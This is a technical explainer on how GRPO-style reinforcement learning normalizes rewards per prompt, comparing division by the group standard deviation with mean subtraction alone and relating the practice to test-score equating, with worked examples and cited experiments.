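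The unit has a further effect when training includes a *KL penalty*, which penalizes drift from the reference policy as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the optimal policy depends on the reward and the penalty's strength β only through their ratio, so doubling the scores on one prompt is equivalent to halving β on that prompt. Suppose the reference policy passes a test 10 percent of the time and β is 0.5. The optimal policy passes 45 percent of the time if a pass is worth 1, and 86 percent if it is worth 2. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would always pass, whatever the unit.

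A developer can also deliberately choose the reward scale for each prompt. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues study training for *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With a pass/fail checker, they prove that pass@k training has the same optimal policy as ordinary training with each prompt's rewards multiplied by k(1 − p*)^(k−1), where p* is the optimal policy's pass rate on that prompt. For k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 when p* is 10 percent and 0.004 when it is 90 percent.

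### The two steps of GRPO

GRPO samples a group of G responses to each prompt, often 8 or 16. If their rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ.

The update for the prompt is the average of Aᵢsᵢ over the group. GRPO adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero and limits how far one update can move the policy. The formulas below leave out these details and the KL penalty.

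Hou notes that replacing every reward r in a group with ar + b, for any positive a, leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO therefore removes both the offset and the unit of the group's rewards, as linear alignment does.

Subtracting the mean is nearly the same as using a *leave-one-out* baseline, which is the average reward of the other G − 1 responses. If bᵢ is this average, then

rᵢ − μ = ((G − 1)/G)(rᵢ − bᵢ).

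The leave-one-out baseline doesn't depend on response i, so subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. Using the group mean instead multiplies every advantage by (G − 1)/G, which is 7/8 for a group of eight. This factor is the same for all prompts, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, as the group grows, the error of the mean-centered gradient estimate approaches that of an estimator that uses the policy's true average reward on each prompt.

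Dividing by σ has a larger effect, because σ differs between prompts and changes as the policy learns.

### The update with a pass/fail checker

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the update when rewards are 1 or 0. Suppose k of the G responses are right. Then

μ = k/G and σ = √(μ(1 − μ)) = √(k(G − k))/G.

Each right response has an advantage of (1 − μ)/σ and each wrong one has −μ/σ. Let s̄₊ be the average score function of the right responses and s̄₋ that of the wrong ones. The right responses make up a share μ of the group, so the average of Aᵢsᵢ is

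μ · ((1 − μ)/σ) · s̄₊ − (1 − μ) · (μ/σ) · s̄₋ = (μ(1 − μ)/σ)(s̄₊ − s̄₋) = σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋).

The last step uses μ(1 − μ) = σ². Without dividing by σ, the update is σ²(s̄₊ − s̄₋). *Dr. GRPO* ("GRPO Done Right") uses this update and also drops GRPO's adjustment for response length.

For a group of eight, the results are:

| Right responses | Advantage of a right response, with division | Advantage of a wrong response, with division | Update size with division (σ) | Update size without division (σ²) |
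|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

An evenly split group has the largest update whether or not we divide by σ. Its update is 1.5 times as large as that of a group with one right response if we divide, and 2.3 times as large if we don't. When researchers say that GRPO overweights very easy and very hard prompts, they mean compared with Dr. GRPO.

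Bay and Yearick describe σ as the length of the update, which is true in their one-parameter example, where s̄₊ − s̄₋ always equals 1. In a real network, the length of the vector s̄₊ − s̄₋ also varies between prompts, so two groups with the same σ can move the policy by different amounts.

### The objective behind the division

In a very large group, k/G is close to the policy's pass rate p on the prompt, and s̄₊ and s̄₋ are close to their averages over all right and all wrong responses. Since s averages zero over all responses,

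p s̄₊ + (1 − p) s̄₋ = 0.

The gradient of p is p s̄₊, and combining these two facts gives

s̄₊ − s̄₋ = ∇p/(p(1 − p)).

Without the division, we multiply this by σ² = p(1 − p) and get ∇p, so Dr. GRPO maximizes the average pass rate. With the division, we multiply by σ and get

∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p),

so GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p. Both Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, and Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived this result.

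The arcsine is a classical transformation for proportions. Estimates of a pass rate from a fixed number of attempts are noisier near 50 percent than near 0 or 100, but on the arcsine scale the noise is about the same everywhere. Raising a pass rate from 0 to 10 percent or from 90 to 100 percent adds 0.64 to GRPO's objective, while raising it from 45 to 55 percent adds only 0.20. All three improvements add the same amount to Dr. GRPO's objective.

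Davis and Recht show that other training rules correspond to other functions of p. One rule divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, and another, *rejection sampling*, trains on the average over only the correct responses. The table gives each rule's approximate objective for large groups and the value of a small increase in pass rate, relative to the same increase at 50 percent.

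| Rule | Objective | Value at p = 5% | Value at p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | p | 1 | 1 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | 2 arcsin √p | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Also divide by the variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 10 | 0.5 |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the pass rate itself. For a single prompt, all the objectives have the same maximum. This is also true for many prompts if the policy is flexible enough to reach a 100 percent pass rate on all of them. The choice of objective matters when improving on one prompt makes the policy worse on another, or when training stops early.

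It also matters under a KL penalty. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes an idealized GRPO that finds the optimal policy in each round, using advantages computed from the previous round's policy. If that policy has a pass rate of p, the new policy's log-odds of passing exceed the reference policy's by

1/(β√(p(1 − p))),

ignoring the small constant in the denominator. This is 2/β at a pass rate of 50 percent and 4.6/β at 5 or 95 percent. A single value of β therefore holds the policy less tightly to the reference on very easy and very hard prompts.

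### Silent groups

If all the responses in a group pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the update. Bay and Yearick call such a group *silent*. Its probability is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

The probability that all eight responses to a prompt get the same reward is less than 1 percent when the pass rate is 50 percent, but 66 percent when the pass rate is 5 percent.

Training can fail to get started if nearly every group has identical rewards, because such groups provide no learning signal. Hou trained a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Before training, the model solved 0.08 percent of the problems when given instructions but no worked examples. At that rate, 99.4 percent of groups of eight would contain no right answer, and a run of 6,400 groups would yield only about 40 with both right and wrong answers. Adding three worked examples to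 the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3 percent, at which about 80 percent of groups would contain both.

Bay and Yearick estimated the silent-group rate for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. By their formula, 44 percent of groups would be silent with eight responses per group, 32 percent with 16, and 17 percent with 64. Drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gave 43 percent. Llama failed every attempt on 4.0 percent of the problems and solved 7.2 percent of them every time. Bay and Yearick treat these problems as silent at any group size, although Llama would also fail all 64 attempts about half of the time on a problem with a true pass rate of 1 percent.

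*DAPO* (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) discards groups whose responses all get the same score and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This makes the average update larger but doesn't shift it toward hard prompts. A prompt with a 5 percent pass rate still enters the batch only when its group contains both passes and failures, so every prompt's expected contribution grows by the same factor. Resampling the same prompt until its group contained both would give more weight to very easy and very hard prompts.

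*BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) keeps groups whose responses all get the same reward and uses past rewards to give them nonzero advantages. It clusters prompts by meaning, tracks the mean and variance of past rewards in each cluster, and blends these with the group's own mean and variance. If a cluster has a past pass rate of 30 percent and the blend weights both sources equally, each response in an all-wrong group has an advantage of −0.46, and each response in an all-right group has an advantage of 1.08. With GRPO, both would be zero. On six mathematical benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.7 percent with BV-Blend and 45.5 percent with GRPO.

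### How group size changes the weights

GRPO reaches its arcsine objective only in the limit of large groups. Bay and Yearick calculate what fraction of the large-group update a group of size G produces on average in their one-parameter model. The fraction is approximately

1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)),

so keeping the shortfall below ε takes a group of about 1/(8εp(1 − p)) responses. For a shortfall of 5 percent, the exact calculation requires 11 responses at a pass rate of 50 percent, 36 at 10 percent and 69 at 5 percent. A group of eight produces 93 percent of the large-group update at a pass rate of 50 percent, but only 54 percent at a pass rate of 5 percent.

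The average of σ² is exactly ((G − 1)/G)p(1 − p), so if we don't divide by σ, small groups shrink the update by the same factor on every prompt. If we do, they shrink it most on very easy and very hard prompts, which undoes much of the extra weight the division gives those prompts. In the one-parameter model, a prompt with a 5 percent pass rate has 19 percent of the weight of a prompt with a 50 percent pass rate when we don't divide by σ. Dividing raises this to 44 percent in the large-group limit, but only to 25 percent with groups of eight.

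The Big-Math results show the same pattern. Bay and Yearick count a prompt as extreme if its pass rate is below 10 or above 90 percent. In the large-group limit, dividing by σ raises the share of gradient weight on extreme prompts from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, it raised the share only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent.

The simulation had 6,000 prompts with initial pass rates drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the average pass rate on the initially hardest quarter of prompts was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Step size may explain some of this gap, because σ is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update unless the learning rate is lowered. Each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so learning one prompt could not affect another.

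A group can fall well short of the large-group update without being too small, because the large-group objective is only one option. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) varied the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of responses in a batch fixed, and performance as a function of compute hardly changed.

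### Bias in small groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) that when only the mean is subtracted, advantages in mixed groups are on average too low for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. With a pass rate of 5 percent and eight responses per group, mixed groups have an average pass rate of 14.9 percent, because they exclude the many groups with no right response, which contribute no gradient. The baseline in mixed groups is therefore about 10 percentage points too high on average.

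The bias among mixed groups and the zero advantages in silent groups combine to give the harmless factor of (G − 1)/G, so this result does not show that training gives hard prompts too little weight. In the example, a wrong response in a mixed group has an average advantage of −0.145, while its true advantage is −0.05. But 70 percent of wrong responses are in silent groups, where the advantage is zero, so the average over all groups is −0.044, or 7/8 of the true value. A right response averages 0.83, which is also 7/8 of its true advantage of 0.95. Yang and colleagues themselves note that the error is zero on average when silent groups are included.

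Dividing by σ prevents this cancellation. At a pass rate of 5 percent, the true standardized advantage of a correct response is 4.36, but no response in a group of eight can have an advantage above 2.65. This gap is another way to see the shortfall that Bay and Yearick calculate.

Yang and colleagues propose a correction that tracks the policy's overall success rate across batches and gives more weight to prompts that are hard relative to it. The correction improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematical benchmarks. These gains could come from the extra weight on hard prompts, even if the original advantages were correct.

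### Graded and noisy rewards

With graded rewards, σ depends on the prompt unit, real differences in quality, and noise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After dividing by σ, both groups have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The division is right if the scorer has compressed the second group's differences by a factor of ten. If the responses in the second group are almost equally good, it magnifies trivial differences. The rewards are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which is true.

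*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in the extreme case, a group of two responses, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only the sign of the reward difference. The better response gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.9 or 0.001.

Several developers have therefore dropped the division for graded rewards. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains models to operate computers, subtracts only the mean because its rewards already have a fixed scale from 0 to 1, and because division would amplify noise when almost all attempts get the same reward. *Part I* (2025), a study of common techniques in reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that dropping the division made training more stable when rewards were highly concentrated. When *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* replaced the division with a fixed factor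 of 6 in its experiment, rewards rose faster and peaked higher.

When outcomes are random, dividing by the group's standard deviation can also change which policy is optimal. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of an event, using the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome as the reward. Suppose the true probability is 80 percent and a group contains two predictions, 80 and 90 percent. The 90 percent prediction earns 0.12 more than the other if the event happens and 0.69 less if it doesn't. On average it earns 0.04 less, so training should favor 80 percent. After division, however, its advantage is +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Its average advantage is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and training favors overconfidence.

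Bereket and Leskovec observed this effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67 and 68 percent, because it depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 50 percent.

Noise in a pass/fail checker is less harmful, but division doesn't fully correct for it. If a checker reverses 10 percent of its verdicts at random, the expected reward is 0.8 times the true reward plus 0.1. GRPO cancels a change of offset and unit when it applies to the actual rewards in a group, but random reversals also add to the spread of those rewards, so the cancellation isn't exact, as Hou argues it is. At a true pass rate of 50 percent, the large-group update is 20 percent smaller than with a perfect checker. At 5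 percent, the checker passes 14 percent of responses and the update is 50 percent smaller. Even so, two models trained with this checker improved 91 and 106 percent as much as with an accurate one.

### Final accuracy with and without division

In controlled comparisons on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong answers, the division usually makes little difference. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with division by each prompt's standard deviation, with division by the whole batch's standard deviation, and with no division, and all three performed similarly. In longer runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, they compared batch-level with prompt-level division, and the estimated final pass rates agreed to within the error margin of 0.02. These runs dropped prompts once their pass rate reached 90 percent, which excluded many of the easy prompts that prompt-level division would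 have favored. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, compared the same three options and also found no significant difference.

Hou's smaller experiment found a difference in the same direction. After 80 steps, two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent accuracy on the validation problems, compared with 52.6 percent for a standard GRPO run. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs of the same method, and Dr. GRPO also handles response length differently.

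Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, report the opposite result for models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation worked better than not dividing or using one standard deviation for all prompts. The benefit appeared in the middle of training, when reward variance differed most between prompts. They argue that the variance of a prompt's rewards is linked to the curvature of the objective, so the division acts as an adaptive step size. On this account, division speeds up learning, which is compatible with Khatri and colleagues' finding that normalization mainly affects how efficiently a model learns and has little effect on its final performance.

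All four comparisons used math problems, where a correct answer earned the same reward on every prompt. They therefore tested the effect of weighting easy and hard prompts more heavily, but not whether division corrects for scorers that use different units on different prompts.

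## Whether per-prompt normalization approximates equating

GRPO standardizes the rewards on each prompt, as Kelley did a century ago with two sets of handwriting grades. One could argue that this puts all prompts on a common scale, much as equating does for exam forms. The argument needs five premises:

1. Standardizing is a form of linear alignment, which testing agencies use to equate exams.
2. The same policy answers every prompt, so the groups of responses are equivalent.
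3. The spread of rewards on a prompt comes from differences in quality, not from noise.
4. The conversion stays the same from one group of responses to the next.
5. All prompts measure the same construct.

Only the claim about linear alignment is true in general. The others hold in some settings but fail in many, though training can still work well when they fail.

### The form of the conversion

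Setting μ_Y to 0 and σ_Y to 1 in the linear alignment formula gives (x − μ_X)/σ_X, which is GRPO's advantage. Standardizing the rewards on two prompts therefore also aligns them with each other. Suppose rewards average 0.6 on one prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.3 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A reward of 0.7 on the first prompt converts to 0.5 on the second, and 0.5 converts back to 0.7, so the conversion is symmetric.

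However, using the right formula is not enough, because it can align even random numbers. Moses describes conditions under which linear alignment is exactly right. The two tests must measure the same construct, and people's true scores (their scores without measurement error) on one test must be a linear function of their true scores on the other. If the tests are also equally reliable, linear alignment in a single population recovers that function. The remaining premises amount to the claim that GRPO meets these conditions.

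### Whether the groups are equivalent

Testing agencies use random assignment to make two groups of people equally able. GRPO converts the scores of individual responses, so its groups are equivalent only if the policy's responses have the same distribution of quality on both prompts. Using the same policy for both prompts doesn't ensure this. In the Big-Math data, for example, Llama-3.1-8B solved some problems on all 64 attempts and others on none.

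Researchers who compare translation systems face the same problem with human raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) describes standardizing each rater's scores so that harsh raters don't dominate the results. This is fair if all raters see translations of similar quality. But a rater who happened to get mostly bad translations would look harsh, and standardizing would raise those translations' scores. In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles ran simulations based on real data from a recurring comparison of translation systems and found that including unusually good or bad systems can change the ranking.

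Training requires less than full equivalence. Let the responses to prompt x have qualities with mean m(x) and standard deviation σ_q(x). If the scorer reports r = a(x)q + c(x), the rewards have mean a(x)m(x) + c(x) and standard deviation a(x)σ_q(x), so

advantage = (q − m(x))/σ_q(x).

Per-prompt normalization removes the scorer's offset and unit. The mean quality m(x) remains, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, so it doesn't affect the expected update. Division replaces the scorer's unit a(x) with 1/σ_q(x), where σ_q(x) is the standard deviation of quality among the policy's responses. This makes units more equal across prompts if a(x) varies proportionally more than σ_q(x) does, and less equal if σ_q(x) varies more.

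### An example that rewards cannot settle

Suppose a policy writes four responses to each of three prompts. The scorer is accurate on prompts B and C, but on prompt A it compresses differences in quality by a factor of ten and adds 0.6.

| Prompt | True qualities | Rewards | Rewards minus their mean | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.62, 0.64, 0.66, 0.68 | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
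| B | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| C | 0.47, 0.49, 0.51, 0.53 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.51, 0.53 | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

On a common scale of quality, the advantages on A and B would be the same size, and those on C would be a tenth as large. Subtracting the mean gives the advantages on C the right size relative to B but makes those on A ten times too small. Also dividing by the standard deviation corrects the advantages on A but makes those on C ten times too large.

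We can't determine from the rewards alone which treatment is right, because A and C have identical rewards once we subtract the mean. The means differ (0.65 and 0.50) but carry no information about the unit. Two anchors of known quality on each prompt would be enough to determine which treatment is right.

A developer can also compromise by setting a floor on the standard deviation. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe training a model for English and eight Indian languages. In one experimental version, they divided by 0.05 whenever a group's standard deviation was smaller than that, so that tiny differences in reward would not cause full-sized updates. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.022 on both A and C, so this floor would reduce the largest advantage on each from 1.34 to 0.6 and leave B unchanged. The advantages on C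 would then be 4.5 times too large instead of ten times, but those on A would be less than half the correct size.

Cases like C occur in practice. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films, books and music in response to Reddit requests, most of which several people had answered. One of the rewards they considered is the share of these people who named the recommended title. This share is defined the same way for every request, so there is no difference in units for division to correct. Suppose 40 people answered a request. One of them named one of the model's eight recommendations, and nobody named the other seven. The reward for the named title is only 0.025, but after division its advantage is the same as if all 40 people had named it.

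In one run with this reward, the policy suddenly drifted far from its starting point after about 850 steps. But when Li, Jiang and colleagues controlled the length of the lists, another model trained normally on the same reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation improved its results. They therefore regard such extreme amplification as a worst case.

### Noise in the spread

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true utility plus noise. If the noise has variance τ², the variance of the rewards on a prompt is approximately

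σ² = (variance of true utility) + τ².

GRPO divides by σ, so advantages have the same spread whether the differences in reward are mostly real or mostly noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on two prompts, while true utility has a standard deviation of 0.3 on one and 0.03 on the other. Noise makes up 10 percent of the reward variance on the first prompt and 92 percent on the second. The noise was equal in the rewards, but it is three times as large in the second prompt's advantages as in the first's. In testing terms, the two prompts have reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.08, whereas equating requires reliabilities that are equal and high.

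*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the lowest possible squared error of a prompt's normalized gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* also tested the division, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and graded rewards from a reward model. Removing the division raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7 to 52.6 percent and its score on a creative writing test from 61.1 to 68.1. With right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, the division had little effect.

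A reward model's unit can vary from prompt to prompt. Division could have corrected for this in the graded test, as equating would, but it made the results worse. Noise may have outweighed any benefit from correcting the units, or the true spread of quality may have varied more than the units did. The experiment measured neither effect, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Estimating the standard deviation from a few responses adds another error. If rewards are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true value, is about

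1/√(2(G − 1)).

For normally distributed rewards, the standard error of a group's estimated standard deviation is about 27 percent of the true value with eight responses, 18 percent with 16 and 9 percent with 64. With eight responses, 95 percent of estimates fall between about half and one and a half times the true value, so two prompts with identical reward distributions can differ in weight by a factor of three in a single training step.

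Much of this error averages out over many groups. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that, for a single prompt, the gap in direction between GRPO's expected update and the true gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/G. The group mean causes less trouble than the standard deviation. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* found in simulations with pass/fail rewards that a gradient estimate from eight responses was almost as accurate as one that used the policy's true average reward.

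Small groups still seem to reduce performance. *EBPO* (2026) combines each group's results with evidence from other prompts on the same topic. With eight responses per prompt, it outperformed GRPO by an average of 11.28 percent on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and GRPO improved as groups grew. More reliable statistics may not explain the whole gain, because the topic-level evidence also adds information when a group has few successes.

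### A conversion that changes with the group

A testing agency works out a conversion once and applies it to everyone who takes the form later, whereas GRPO works out a new one for each group. A response's advantage therefore depends on which other responses happen to be in its group. *MC-GRPO* (2026) gives an example in which a response with a reward of 0.5 has a positive advantage in a group of eight and a negative one in a group of four.

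*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates how adding artificial failures to a group of right answers changes their advantages. In a group of eight right answers, every advantage is zero. Adding one failure gives each of those same eight answers an advantage of 0.33, adding eight gives each 0.97, and adding 24 gives each 1.70.

Training has a similar effect. Suppose the policy becomes more consistent on a prompt, so that the standard deviation of quality falls from 0.2 to 0.1. A gain of 0.1 in quality raises the advantage by 0.5 early in training and by 1.0 later. Ge and Liang observed that the scaling factors of different prompts spread apart as the policy learned some problems faster than others.

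Group size can even affect the final policy that training produces. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* analyzes a reward with a diversity bonus, under which a trained policy keeps using two different answers. Without division, the theory predicts that one answer ends with probability 0.875 in groups of four and 0.792 in groups of eight. With division, the predictions are 0.686 and 0.713, and policies trained from a 9-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of them.

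A developer could keep the conversion stable by computing each prompt's mean and standard deviation from the scores of a frozen reference policy's responses, but those responses may also vary more in quality on some prompts than on others.

### Whether prompts measure one construct

Raj and colleagues trained their released model with GRPO on four task families: mathematics, multiple-choice questions, structured output and office tasks that require tools. Accuracy rose by 36 percentage points on the MATH benchmark and by 27 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But the model's score for extracting answers from texts in Indian languages fell from 36.5 to 17.2. After training, it answered 92 percent of these questions in English, which seems to be the main reason for the drop.

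None of the four rewards required an answer in the requested language. Dividing by the standard deviation gave the advantages from all four families the same spread, but each reward still measured only what its own checker tested. Dropping the division would not have added the missing language requirement either.

Even attempts at a single task may require different standards. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained programming agents partly on comparisons the policy made between its own attempts. Their method compares failed attempts by how much progress they made, and successful ones by how efficiently the agent worked and how well it checked the result. Wu and colleagues state that the resulting scores are relative to one task and do not form a quality scale shared across tasks.

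In their main experiments, they used only the comparisons of failed attempts. They standardized the resulting scores within each task, set those near the mean to zero, and rescaled the rest so that the largest bonus or penalty was 0.15. Because the standardization comes first, a group of almost equally good attempts gets the same maximum bonus or penalty as a group of very different ones, just as GRPO inflates the differences on prompt C. The 0.15 limit keeps any failed attempt from scoring higher than a successful one. The method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 32.1 to 34.7 percent, so relative scores can be useful for training without a common scale.

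### Pass/fail checkers

An accurate pass/fail checker gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one. These scores already mean the same thing on every prompt, so, unlike with prompt A, there is no compressed scale to correct. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation only reweights prompts by difficulty, giving more weight to very easy and very hard ones.

Li, Jiang and colleagues show that this effect is limited in small groups. If a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers, its standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. This limit may be one reason division mattered so little in the mathematics experiments. Graded rewards have no comparable limit, since a group's standard deviation can be arbitrarily small.

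Division also doesn't remove the bias that Yang and colleagues found in mixed groups. On a prompt with a pass rate of 95 percent, the true standardized advantage of a right answer is 0.23, but the smallest possible estimate from a mixed group of eight is 0.38.

If one checker gives 1 for a right answer and another gives 10, division corrects the difference in units. But a developer can see this difference in the code and fix it by dividing the second checker's scores by 10, without estimating anything from the responses. Division can't correct a difference in strictness. If one programming problem has three tests and another has 300, a pass on the first is weaker evidence that the program works, however the scores are rescaled.

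### Subtracting the mean without dividing

Raj and colleagues chose not to divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards when they trained a judge model. The judge rates the helpfulness of two responses and picks the better one. It earns 4 points for picking the right response and loses points if its ratings are far from the reference ratings. In 78 percent of groups, all the sampled verdicts picked the same response, so the rewards differed mainly because of the penalties on the ratings.

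Suppose half of the verdicts in one group are right and earn 4 points, while the other half are wrong and earn 0. In a second group, all the verdicts are right, but half earn 4 points and half earn 3.9 because their ratings are slightly off. If we subtract each group's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both groups have advantages of +1 and −1, so a tiny error in the ratings counts as much as choosing the wrong response. If we subtract only the mean, the advantages are +2 and −2 in the first group and +0.05 and −0.05 in the second.

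Raj and colleagues left out the division to avoid amplifying such small differences. They could do so because they had designed the reward and knew that a point meant the same thing in every group. The finished judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, while a judge nine times as large scored 87.3. They report no run with division, so this result doesn't show that leaving it out helped.

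### What training needs

The best reply to these objections is that training doesn't require equating, since a policy gradient needs only differences in comparable units. Within a single prompt, division does little harm. *SocialRL* shows that if the sampled responses are independent, division in a large group scales the update without changing its direction. An exception is when a random outcome affects the whole group, as in the gene-editing predictions of Bereket and Leskovec. Otherwise, division mainly affects how much weight each prompt gets, and the right weighting depends partly on what the developer wants.

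Giving every prompt equal influence may be sensible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations* notes that standardizing raters makes sense if we trust them all equally. Similarly, a developer who can't tell whether a prompt is like A or like C may prefer to treat all prompts alike. Without division, arbitrary features of the scorer would determine the weights. But the same paper also describes the view that expert raters who mark more errors may be more thorough and deserve more weight. A wide spread of rewards on a prompt could likewise reflect real differences in quality.

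GRPO gives prompts equal influence only in a limited sense. The squared advantages have the same average in every group with unequal rewards, but groups with equal rewards contribute nothing. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues scored 70 percent of prompts with a judge and the other 30 percent with pass/fail checkers. All the judge's groups had unequal rewards, but 35 to 49 percent of the checkers' groups had equal rewards, and the training program discarded them. This reduced the checkers' share of the training signal from 30 to about 20 percent.

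Ge and Liang found that division can also speed up learning. After 300 steps, their 1.5-billion-parameter model had higher training accuracy with division than with mean subtraction alone, by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones, but the gap later narrowed. The two methods performed about equally well with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems. The rewards were pass/fail, so these gains support using division to adjust step sizes, not to correct a scorer's units.

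### The six requirements applied to GRPO

Among the weaker forms of linking, GRPO most resembles battery scaling, because an advantage measures a response against the policy's other responses to the same prompt. GRPO comes closest to equating when the prompts are similar, the scorer is precise but its units differ between prompts, and the policy's responses have the same distribution of quality on every prompt. If the scores are used only for training, mean quality can differ between prompts as long as the spread is the same.

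| Requirement | What happens in GRPO | When it approximately holds |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Fails across task families such as proofs and poems | All prompts come from one family and test the same skill |
| Same conditions | Fails if instructions, token limits or scoring rules differ | One scorer applies the same rules to every prompt under the same limits |
| Equal and high reliability | Fails if noise makes up more of the spread on some prompts, or if groups are small | The scorer is precise and groups are large |
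| Equity | Fails if equally good responses get different advantages on different prompts | Quality has the same mean and spread on every prompt |
| Population invariance | Fails because each group of responses produces a new conversion | The policy changes little, or the statistics come from a frozen policy |
| Symmetry | Holds, because each linear conversion is reversible | The rewards in each group are not all equal |

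## Normalizing over task families, batches and separate rewards

GRPO computes a mean and a standard deviation for each prompt, but a developer can also compute them over a task family, a whole batch or one of several rewards. This choice determines which differences remain, because subtracting a set's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes differences in average and spread between sets but keeps the relative sizes of differences within each set.

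### Games with large scores

The problem is older than language models. In the 2010s, researchers tested reinforcement learning on Atari video games, where one action might earn a single point in one game and thousands in another. When an agent learned several games at once, the games with the largest scores dominated its updates. An early fix was to clip every reward to the range −1 to 1, but this made a small bonus count as much as a huge one.

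PopArt, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, instead rescales the targets of the network that predicts future scores. It tracks the mean and standard deviation of the targets and trains the network on the standardized values. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same when converted back into points. A later version for many games keeps separate statistics for each game. The aim is only to stop any game from dominating training, so nobody has to decide how many points in one game are worth a point in another.

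### Which standard deviation to divide by

Suppose a batch contains two task families with two prompts each, and two responses to each prompt. In the first family, the responses score 0.8 and 1.0 on prompt 1a, and 0.0 and 0.2 on prompt 1b. In the second, they score 0.4 and 0.6 on prompt 2a, and 0.48 and 0.52 on prompt 2b. We subtract each prompt's mean and then divide by one of several quantities. The table gives the advantage of the better response to each prompt.

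| Divide by | 1a | 1b | 2a | 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation of the prompt's rewards | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Root mean square of the prompts' standard deviations in the family | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation of all rewards in the family | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.39 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation of all mean-centered rewards in the batch | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.23 |

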